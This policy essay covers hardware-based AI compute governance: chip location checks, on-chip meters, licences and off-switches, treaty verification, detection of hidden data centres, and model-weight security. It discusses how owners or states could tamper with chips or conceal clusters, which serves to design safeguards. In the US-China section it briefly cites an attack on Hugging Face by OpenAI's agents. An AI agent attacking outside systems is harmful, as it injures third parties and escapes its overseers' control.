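The Chip Security Act would require a check on every advanced AI chip that leaves the United States. The original bill of May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose location verification (quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), which lists it with two other bills on chip exports.

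On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep the Act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They also said that the text had changed little. For the Act to become law, Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

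The March version is looser than the original. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Commerce has a year, instead of 180 days, to require basic checks, and may accept software, firmware, hardware or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Companies must report any chip whose location they cannot confirm, and any sign of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the Act becomes law in December 2026, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030.

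One weakness of the Act is that it would let Commerce accept inventory software, which the CSET researchers judged too insecure. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also rightly points out that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand or borrow some to fill the gaps. Commerce could fix both problems in its own rules by requiring delay checks wherever they work and unannounced visits elsewhere.

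Chip companies opposed the bill. In July 2025 industry groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility first. According to Eastland, a group that included Nvidia had also argued that tracking chips was untested and might be impossible. Nvidia may have taken a different view in private. It told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the requirements were technically doable, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report relayed by Newsroom America.

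Nvidia has since built such a system. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* describes it as originally optional. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips would have to use it (TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). The software, Fleet Intelligence, collects each chip's network delay, power use, temperature and configuration. The chip signs the data with its built-in key, and Nvidia's servers check them, as CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains. BIS can use the results in audits.

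This largely answers the claim that location checks are infeasible, though nobody has yet published results from the wider use of the software. The requirement also leaves out foreign buyers who don't rent out their chips, and a smuggler's front company could claim to be one. Nvidia runs the servers that do the checking, and it earns money from every sale. A regulator should run its own servers, or at least test Nvidia's results with surprise inspections.

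On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China on shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). A location check might well have exposed the alleged smuggling early. If the buyer had been required to connect the servers within a month of delivery, a missed connection would have alerted investigators, regardless of what was on the shipping papers.

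### Counting operations on the chip

An on-chip meter counts the operations a chip performs, so a regulator does not have to rely on a developer's own figure for training compute. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Using them would be the cheapest approach because the circuits already exist. But engineers built them to find faults, and owners can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers these counters the weakest design against cheating and would use them only for domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

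A reading from one chip reveals little about a model. An H100 that runs for 30 days at 40 per cent efficiency performs about 10^21 FLOP, whether it is training a new model or running an existing one for customers. About 9,600 such readings would add up to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To apply that threshold, the regulator must know which chips worked on the same model and avoid counting the same work twice.

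A meter could also stop a chip after a set number of operations, but a limit on each chip would not cap the total used to train a model. If every chip stopped after 10^21 FLOP, a developer with 20,000 chips could still train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit would have to apply to a group of chips, which would need a secure way to share their operation counts.

### Licences and off-switches

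Under offline licensing, a chip needs a signed message from an authority to keep working at full speed. The message permits a certain amount of computing, or use until a certain date. The owner loads it onto the chip, which checks the signature and counts down the remaining computing or time. The chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the authority, so the method also works in a data centre cut off from the internet.

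Ansari describes a version by the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic technique is commercially proven. But Intel's customers have much less reason to break the lock than smugglers would.

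An authority could renew a chip's licence only after a successful location check, an inspection or an honest report on large training runs. The licence alone doesn't prove where the chip is or how it is used, so its effectiveness depends on these conditions.

If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an attacker has to defeat only one circuit. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, has designed a chip with thousands of small off-switches instead. Each switch independently checks the licence and controls a piece of logic the chip needs. When the licensed allowance runs out, the switches disable that logic and the chip produces errors. An attacker would have to disable a very large number of switches to get a useful chip.

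Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks that 40,000 is too few once the blocks include protection against known physical attacks. Even at four times the size, they would take up only 2 per cent of the chip, so space is unlikely to be the obstacle. The greater drawbacks are the design work, the testing and the risk that a faulty block disables an honest customer's chip.

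### A separate guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the controls in a second processor, called the "guarantee processor", beside the AI chip. All instructions and data pass through this processor, and a sealed enclosure surrounds both. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the guarantee processor erases its secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

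Because the guarantee processor handles everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, it could be used to prove much more than a meter could. It could add up the compute used for one model without counting any of it twice. It could also record a hash of the training data, a short code that is calculated from the data and changes if they are altered. The developer could later prove which data it had used without having handed them over in advance. By accounting for all of a chip's work, the processor could also support a developer's claim that it did not carry out a forbidden training run.

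A mechanism built into AI chips can also control which chips may work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that this could verify how a cluster is connected and, if regulations required it, limit the number of linked chips. It could also protect model weights from theft, which would give owners a reason to adopt it. Limits on links would be less effective against training methods that need little communication between chips.

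Petrie and the other designers of FlexHEG are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they can apply. Strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Nobody has published how much passing all data through a second processor would slow the AI chip, and losing even a tenth of a cluster's speed would cost a developer a great deal of money. This second processor is also a single point of failure, whereas the off-switch design spreads its checks across the chip but has no sealed boundary around them.

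### How mature the designs are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on compute, only some of which are in chips. The ratings are currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. All the currently deployable mechanisms, such as billing records, power readings, trade data, inspections and export licences, work from outside the chip. The mechanisms most needed for treaties, such as on-chip meters, proof of how a model was trained and off-switches, are among the least mature. Treaties need them because states that distrust each other need evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's honesty, whereas a national regulator can order a company to hand over its records.

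The ratings come from one researcher, Ansari, who interpreted published work and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Secret or unpublished projects could be further along. The last column below is a judgement about what each design could do once it works.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Whom it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term in software; research needed for strong protection against tampering | Resellers and smugglers who cannot extract a chip's key |
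| On-chip meter | Requires research and development | Companies that under-report, if they cannot alter the readings |
| Offline licensing | Requires research and development | Buyers of smuggled chips, until somebody finds a cheap way round the check |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires research and development | Buyers without a specialised chip laboratory |
| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | Requires research and development | Companies, and states that also accept inspections |

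A government can therefore write location checks into law now. It should not make a law depend on any of the other four mechanisms until somebody has built a working version of it and paid independent experts to attack it.

### When evidence of tampering is enough

No chip can resist every attack by an owner with unlimited time and equipment, but Ansari argues that it doesn't have to. A tamper-proof device prevents interference, while a tamper-evident one allows it but leaves a trace that an inspector can find. Nuclear inspectors rely on such evidence, since a state can break the seal on a container but cannot easily hide that it did.

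The protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. Companies that want to avoid fees or reports would mostly try to change the firmware or disguise their work, and signature checks on current chips already make changing the firmware difficult. Well-funded criminal groups could also interfere with a chip's power supply or measure its electrical activity to learn its secrets. States have laboratories that can open a chip and alter individual circuits. This is slow, and Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do it to thousands of chips one by one.

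The rule from the first section, that evasion pays when G > C + pF, shows when evidence of tampering is enough to deter an attack. A state that has accepted inspections faces a real chance, p, of being caught and a serious penalty, F, so the cost of the attack, C, can be modest. If a chip is smuggled into a country that admits no inspectors, p is close to zero because nobody will look for the evidence. The chip's defences must then cost more to defeat than the chip is worth to its new owner.

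When chips show evidence of tampering, inspectors are likely to detect a large violation by examining a small random sample. Suppose a state has 100,000 declared chips and has altered 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent. If inspectors examine 300 chips chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If they recognise an altered chip only half the time, the chance of discovery falls to about 78 per cent, and they would need to examine about 600 chips to raise it back to 95 per cent. The calculation covers only declared chips, so inspectors also need a reliable count of the chips the state has. They also need to inspect often, because a large training run may take only a month or two.

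This reasoning does not apply to attacks that are hard to discover but easy to repeat. Anyone who knew of a flaw in the licence-checking software could use it to unlock every chip of that model. Such flaws are a concern because researchers have repeatedly found ways into Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors. A state could also tamper with a design or a factory so that every chip has the same hidden weakness. The sampled chips would then match each other and look normal, so inspectors would have to compare some of them with the original design. Manufacturers would also need a secure way to repair firmware on chips already in use.

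### Privacy, security and foreign trust

In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently because of American plans to track them. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors and argued that they never should. In Nvidia's view, foreign customers may stop trusting its products if they contain either tracking or backdoors.

A delay check requires neither a kill switch nor access to a customer's data. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause doesn't stop a company from adding a kill switch, or a later law from requiring one.

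Chinese officials also have a reason for suspicion that nothing in the Act would remove. If a chip accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, then Nvidia, a company under American law, controls what future updates do, with or without location checks. Publishing the code and letting foreign experts examine it would help, which is why the FlexHEG designers recommend openly published designs for the guarantee processor.

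The privacy risk depends on what data a system collects. To locate a chip, a server needs only the chip's identity and the delay of its reply. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power use and other operating conditions, so a customer could reasonably worry that a rival or a foreign government might learn when the customer is training a large model. A law on location checks should limit collection to the data needed for the check, set a deadline for deleting the data and forbid other uses.

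Remote control over licences carries a larger risk. If the licensing authority's computers fail or are hacked, hospitals and companies could lose the use of chips they own. The authority could also withhold licences in a trade dispute. American companies design most advanced chips, so other countries would be giving the US government power over part of their economies. Ansari expects many states to refuse, and even the FlexHEG designers thought governments would see fully automatic enforcement as a violation of their sovereignty.

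Several governments could share the authority to renew chip licenses. If five governments must all approve a renewal, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. If only three of the five must approve, no single government can shut the chips down, but three can license a project that the other two consider dangerous. Nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

Buyers who dislike these conditions may turn to other suppliers. Transformer reports concern that mandatory tracking would help Huawei, although Huawei's chips lagged well behind in quality and quantity in 2025. A monthly location check gives buyers less reason to switch than a licence that a foreign government can withdraw. Governments that want location checks soon should therefore keep them separate, in law and in the firmware, from any power to turn a chip off.

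## Verifying limits on AI development between states

A government can order its own companies to report their training runs, but it cannot order another state to do so. A government is unlikely to accept an international limit on AI development unless it can check that its rivals are complying. This requires knowing about nearly all the chips that could be used to break the agreement, including any that a rival has hidden.

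Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks for inspectors: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing all newly made chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that a state has not declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because small sites are hard to find and the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. The eight proposals they compared nevertheless concentrate on monitored sites, and leave open how two rival states would check each other's enforcement and how states should respond to a violation.

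### Checking the work at known sites

Inspectors at a data centre can see the chips but not what the chips are computing. The operator will not simply show them, because the model's weights and the training methods are commercial secrets and perhaps military ones. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check large training runs without handing those secrets to a rival. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) The scheme works roughly like this:

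1. From time to time, each chip's firmware takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and stores a hash of them on the chip.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer has to match each hash to a training run in its records.
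5. Inspectors re-run short stretches of that training, starting from one saved copy of the weights, to see whether they arrive at the next.
6. If the record holds up, they use it to work out how much compute the run took and whether it followed the rules.

Inspectors need only a small random sample, as they do when looking for altered chips. If a state secretly used a tenth of its declared chips for a banned run, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips.

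Re-running a sample of the work also takes little compute. If a developer has divided its record into 1,000 stretches and faked 50 of them, inspectors who re-run 60 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fake. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, re-running 60 stretches would take 1,000 H100s about 17 days. The two sides would have to control the inspectors' cluster jointly, because a side that controlled it alone could copy the weights.

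The scheme still has weaknesses. Chips can round and add numbers slightly differently each time, so a re-run rarely matches the original exactly. Inspectors therefore have to allow a margin of error, which a cheat could exploit. A developer might also fake a record that leads to the right weights, and Shavit considered how to design a record that nobody can fake an open research problem. Reinforcement learning, which developers used much less in 2023, makes the records longer because they must also include the model's attempts at each problem and the scores it received.

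Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so that verification does not depend on any single method. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, attached to the chips, that can measure network traffic and power use. The other three rely on people through, for example, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

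If six layers each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, independently of one another, the chance of all six missing it would be under 2 per cent. But layers of the same type can fail together. A government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The attached devices may be the most useful layer between rivals, since the two sides could build them together and China would not have to trust security features designed by an American company. The devices might also work on Chinese chips that lack such features, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether the devices can cover every case.

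If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, they can insist that the chips be switched off. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), would require this and continuous verification that the chips stay off. It would also gather chips into monitored facilities, which none of the other seven proposals requires. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort, because one switch can cut the power to a whole site. But it is reliable only while the host government admits inspectors, because a state that expels them can turn the power back on the same day. The other parties therefore need to agree beforehand how they would respond.

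### Tracking new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to installation at a monitored site. By default, the agreement would bar transfers to anywhere else, and it would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this feasible today because few companies make advanced chips, package them or supply their memory. If tracking failed, states could stop making the chips altogether.

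Missing chips matter more when an agreement covers smaller clusters. MIRI's draft requires monitoring of clusters with 16 or more H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to notice if one small delivery went missing. Secret chip factories might also become feasible if a violation required fewer or simpler chips. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be easier to find than the site where its chips were used. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover consumer graphics chips, which are too numerous to track in this way.

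China's openly operating chip industry is a more immediate problem. Inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's, and China would have to let foreigners count the output of an industry it is building to avoid depending on them. A government that wants such an agreement could start by asking for access to packaging and memory plants, where inspectors could count finished chips without seeing their designs.

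If tracking succeeds, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because no new ones can reach hidden sites later. The hidden stock would then shrink as chips broke down, although better training methods would let developers do more with the remaining chips.

### Accounting for existing chips

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. The facilities Epoch AI has identified hold only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. It looked for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so inspectors with access to company records would find many more.

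Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the other 4.5 million chips to their owners, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips could also fill 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. To rule out even one such site by counting alone, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.05 per cent of the world's chips. A million chips is about 5 per cent, so they would have to reduce the number of missing chips roughly 100-fold.

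Operators could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken and scrapped. If they falsely reported scrapping 1 per cent of all chips each year, they could divert 202,000 chips, enough for 20 hidden sites. An agreement should require operators to destroy broken chips in front of an inspector. Governments could improve their records of chips before any agreement exists, for example by requiring owners to register their chips and report each sale. These records would also help to enforce export controls.

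### Finding hidden sites

Analysts can recognise data centres from above mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, which is released through tall cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The chips need a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building therefore looks suspicious.

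Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can find most undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that the chances of finding a site fall sharply below that size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or a supermarket. The equipment for a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit.

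This figure rests on one study that used public data. Joshua Clymer (2025) built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show how small a site must be to escape notice, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The amount of computing power that can go unnoticed will also grow as chips become more efficient, because satellites detect the cooling. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, a site that just escapes notice will have twice the computing power.

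Electricity records provide an independent way to check for data centres. Unlike an office, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. A site with 100 H100 chips needs only about 100 kilowatts, which makes it hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary businesses. Inspectors also need the electricity company's cooperation, and the company's records do not cover sites that generate their own power.

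Other methods work best when inspectors already suspect a particular site. Ground sensors can detect vibration from pumps and fans, even when the equipment is underground, but someone has to install them nearby. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can bar them from its airspace. Intercepting communications reveals little, because a training run's heavy data traffic stays inside the building.

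All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They regard this as one of the least certain parts of their analysis. The expense of gathering better evidence would be small compared with the harm from a failed treaty. A government could ask one team to disguise several of its own data centres and another to find them, then use the results to decide what limits it could enforce.

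### What a hidden site could do

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent efficiency, as in the first section's example, would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in nine and a half months. It could match the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 in under ten days and that of Llama 3.1 405B in less than four months.

Whether this would break an agreement depends on the limit, and four of the eight proposals set one. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban it above 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would ban it above 10^27 and require licences for smaller projects. The table lists the limits, taken from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the time a hidden site would need to reach each ban threshold.

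| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Monitoring or licences from | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s | Time for 100,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s | 3 days | 7 hours |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10^25 | None given | 29 days | 3 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 FLOP, or about 100 H100s | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s | 8 years | 9.5 months |

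The highest limits are the easiest to verify, partly because they forbid so little. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would allow a training run with twice the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The limit in MIRI's draft, 10^24 FLOP, would have forbidden even DeepSeek's V3. It comes much closer to halting development, but a hidden site could exceed it within days, so the draft depends on finding nearly every cluster. If inspectors could account for every group of more than 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay hidden would need about five years to reach the limit.

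Satellites cannot provide that assurance. All three proposals that require monitoring or licences set the threshold far below 10,000 H100s, so they rely on chip records, inspections and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten classify *Toward a Global Regime* and *Keep the Future Human* as having no method for finding hidden sites. Two of the proposals also cap the speed of clusters, *A Narrow Path* at the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s and *Keep the Future Human* at about 100,000. The range in which nobody can rule out a disguised site also runs from about 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

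Negotiators can test a proposed limit with a simple formula. The time a hidden site needs to break it is

t = F / (N × s × u)

where F is the limit in FLOP, N the number of hidden chips, s the speed of each chip and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. The limit is enforceable by searching only if inspectors can usually find the site in less time than t. If they expect to need a year to find a site with 10,000 H100s, the limit has to be at least 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. For 100,000 H100s it has to be ten times higher. A lower limit requires chip records good enough to show that no such site exists.

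Better training methods also help a hidden site. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^26 about two years from now, and the smaller site could then train it in less than ten months instead of eight years. The parties would have to improve their chip records each time before lowering the limit.

A limit on training also doesn't cover models that already exist. A state with a hidden site could run a published or stolen model there without training anything. MIRI's draft separately bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, but 10,000 H100s would reach that threshold in seven hours.

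### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Many proposals borrow from nuclear treaties. Ansari describes a plan by Belfield for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The plan also includes a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up the right to nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

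Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on a scarce physical input. Few states can enrich uranium, and few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors can concentrate on a small number of plants. Chips should be easier to account for than uranium because each chip can be identified individually, whereas plants handle uranium in bulk and inspectors' measurements always contain small errors.

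Once the chips have been produced, limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can swab a surface in a plant and find particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, but a chip used for a banned training run looks like any other unless it kept a log. Seismometers around the world can detect a nuclear test, whereas nothing outside the building registers the end of a training run. Inspectors can remove plutonium from a state that has broken the rules, but if they find a hidden data centre after the training has finished, somebody may already have copied the weights elsewhere.

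The amount needed for a violation is also more stable for nuclear weapons. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount a state could make into a bomb, and this amount does not fall several-fold each year. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would also take about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP, so an AI treaty with that limit would need inspections at least monthly.

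Iraq's nuclear programme shows the danger of inspecting only the sites a state declares. In the 1980s the IAEA checked those sites while the government worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to some undeclared places. All of the eight AI proposals except *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* likewise include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to see a suspicious site at short notice.

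One approach, used in Cold War arms control, is to limit what the other side can count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, because satellites could see silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. They also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. An AI treaty could copy this by requiring states to list every data centre above 10 megawatts and not disguise any. Disguising a site would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors who found one would not have to prove what its chips had computed.

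The nuclear comparison therefore supports counting chips and large sites more than policing every training run. It also gives little reason to expect quick results. The superpowers had nuclear weapons for more than two decades before they agreed to those limits, and the technology they counted changed far more slowly than AI does.

### What the United States and China have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House used nearly the same words but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The two militaries also agreed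 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

The governments left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American officials also ruled out going much further. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

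In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He said they were still establishing the channel for warnings. Comparing methods could make later agreements easier, because each country's inspectors would at least know how the other tests models.

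Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI launch major military operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

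Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. They may eventually include a limit on AI development, but by the end of November neither government had announced such a limit or a way to verify one. Neither had explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

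That understanding would be especially hard to verify, because whether a person approved a strike depends on an army's procedures and software. Satellites cannot observe these, and states are unlikely to open them to a rival. Counting chips is easier, but it would require access that the United States and China have not publicly discussed.

The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could make progress without agreeing to inspections. They could define the incidents that each side must report, using the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a test case. They could also promise to notify each other before the largest training runs begin, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to do for ballistic missile launches. More ambitiously, they could exchange chip counts. Each government could compare the other's figures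 with its own intelligence, and any discrepancies would show where inspectors should look first if the two countries ever agreed on a limit.

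## Protecting model weights and confining models

A state with hidden chips could steal a dangerous model instead of training one. Theft would defeat other policies too. A thief isn't bound by the conditions of a developer's licence. A staged release, in which a developer first offers a model only to vetted customers, does little good if a criminal group already has a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. A country that has built a lead through years of chip controls could quickly lose most of it if a rival copied the model's weights.

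RAND (2024) explains that thieves would want a model's weights in particular because the weights are the product of the whole training process and a thief needs little else to use them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights still needs to know the model's architecture, which the file itself may reveal, and needs chips to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

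### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers a developer can probably stop | Examples of what it takes |
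|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Regular updates, multifactor login, a reputable cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
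| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

A developer's security level depends on its weakest point. Guards and encryption don't help if an engineer leaves a spare copy of the weights on an ordinary server. SL2 offers no protection against employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

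The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

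There is little public evidence about which level developers meet. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had added more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly the aim of SL3. Neither statement is an independent assessment. If they are still roughly right, a government should assume that a determined foreign state could steal a leading model.

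### The draft standard for SL5

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first draft of a standard for the highest security level, SL5. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that consulted security staff from leading developers. The draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is mainly for developers that are close to automating their own AI research and whose best models are worth more used internally than sold. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so that developers could start in time to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

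The developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet. Inside this network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", small groups of machines that run only tested and cryptographically signed programs. Researchers could not write and run code interactively in the enclaves, but they could experiment more freely on the rest of the isolated network if they didn't need direct access to the weights. People who study a model's internal workings to find out whether it is safe need that access, so the restrictions would slow safety research too.

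Each enclave would have to fit in one building, with no direct connection to other enclaves. Staff would move large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. This might rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange updates by drive once a day, but call the idea speculative. They want to know whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be secure enough against a state attacker.

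The buildings would follow rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret material. Walls would block radio signals, because an attacker can learn secrets from the faint emissions of electronic equipment. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls would be forbidden, and at least two authorised people would have to be there at all times. Researchers in another city could work only from an office built to the same standard.

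The chips are harder to change. A chip must decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and an attacker who controls the surrounding computer or opens the chip might then read them. The draft requires chips that block the host computer from their memory, encrypt the data they exchange, resist tampering and run only signed code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory protection depends on the computer's main processor, and Nvidia doesn't claim that they withstand physical attack. A developer would have to negotiate these features years ahead, while the chipmaker is still designing the chip. It may be safest to allow only a fixed set of verified operations on such chips, but this would make it harder for researchers to try new methods.

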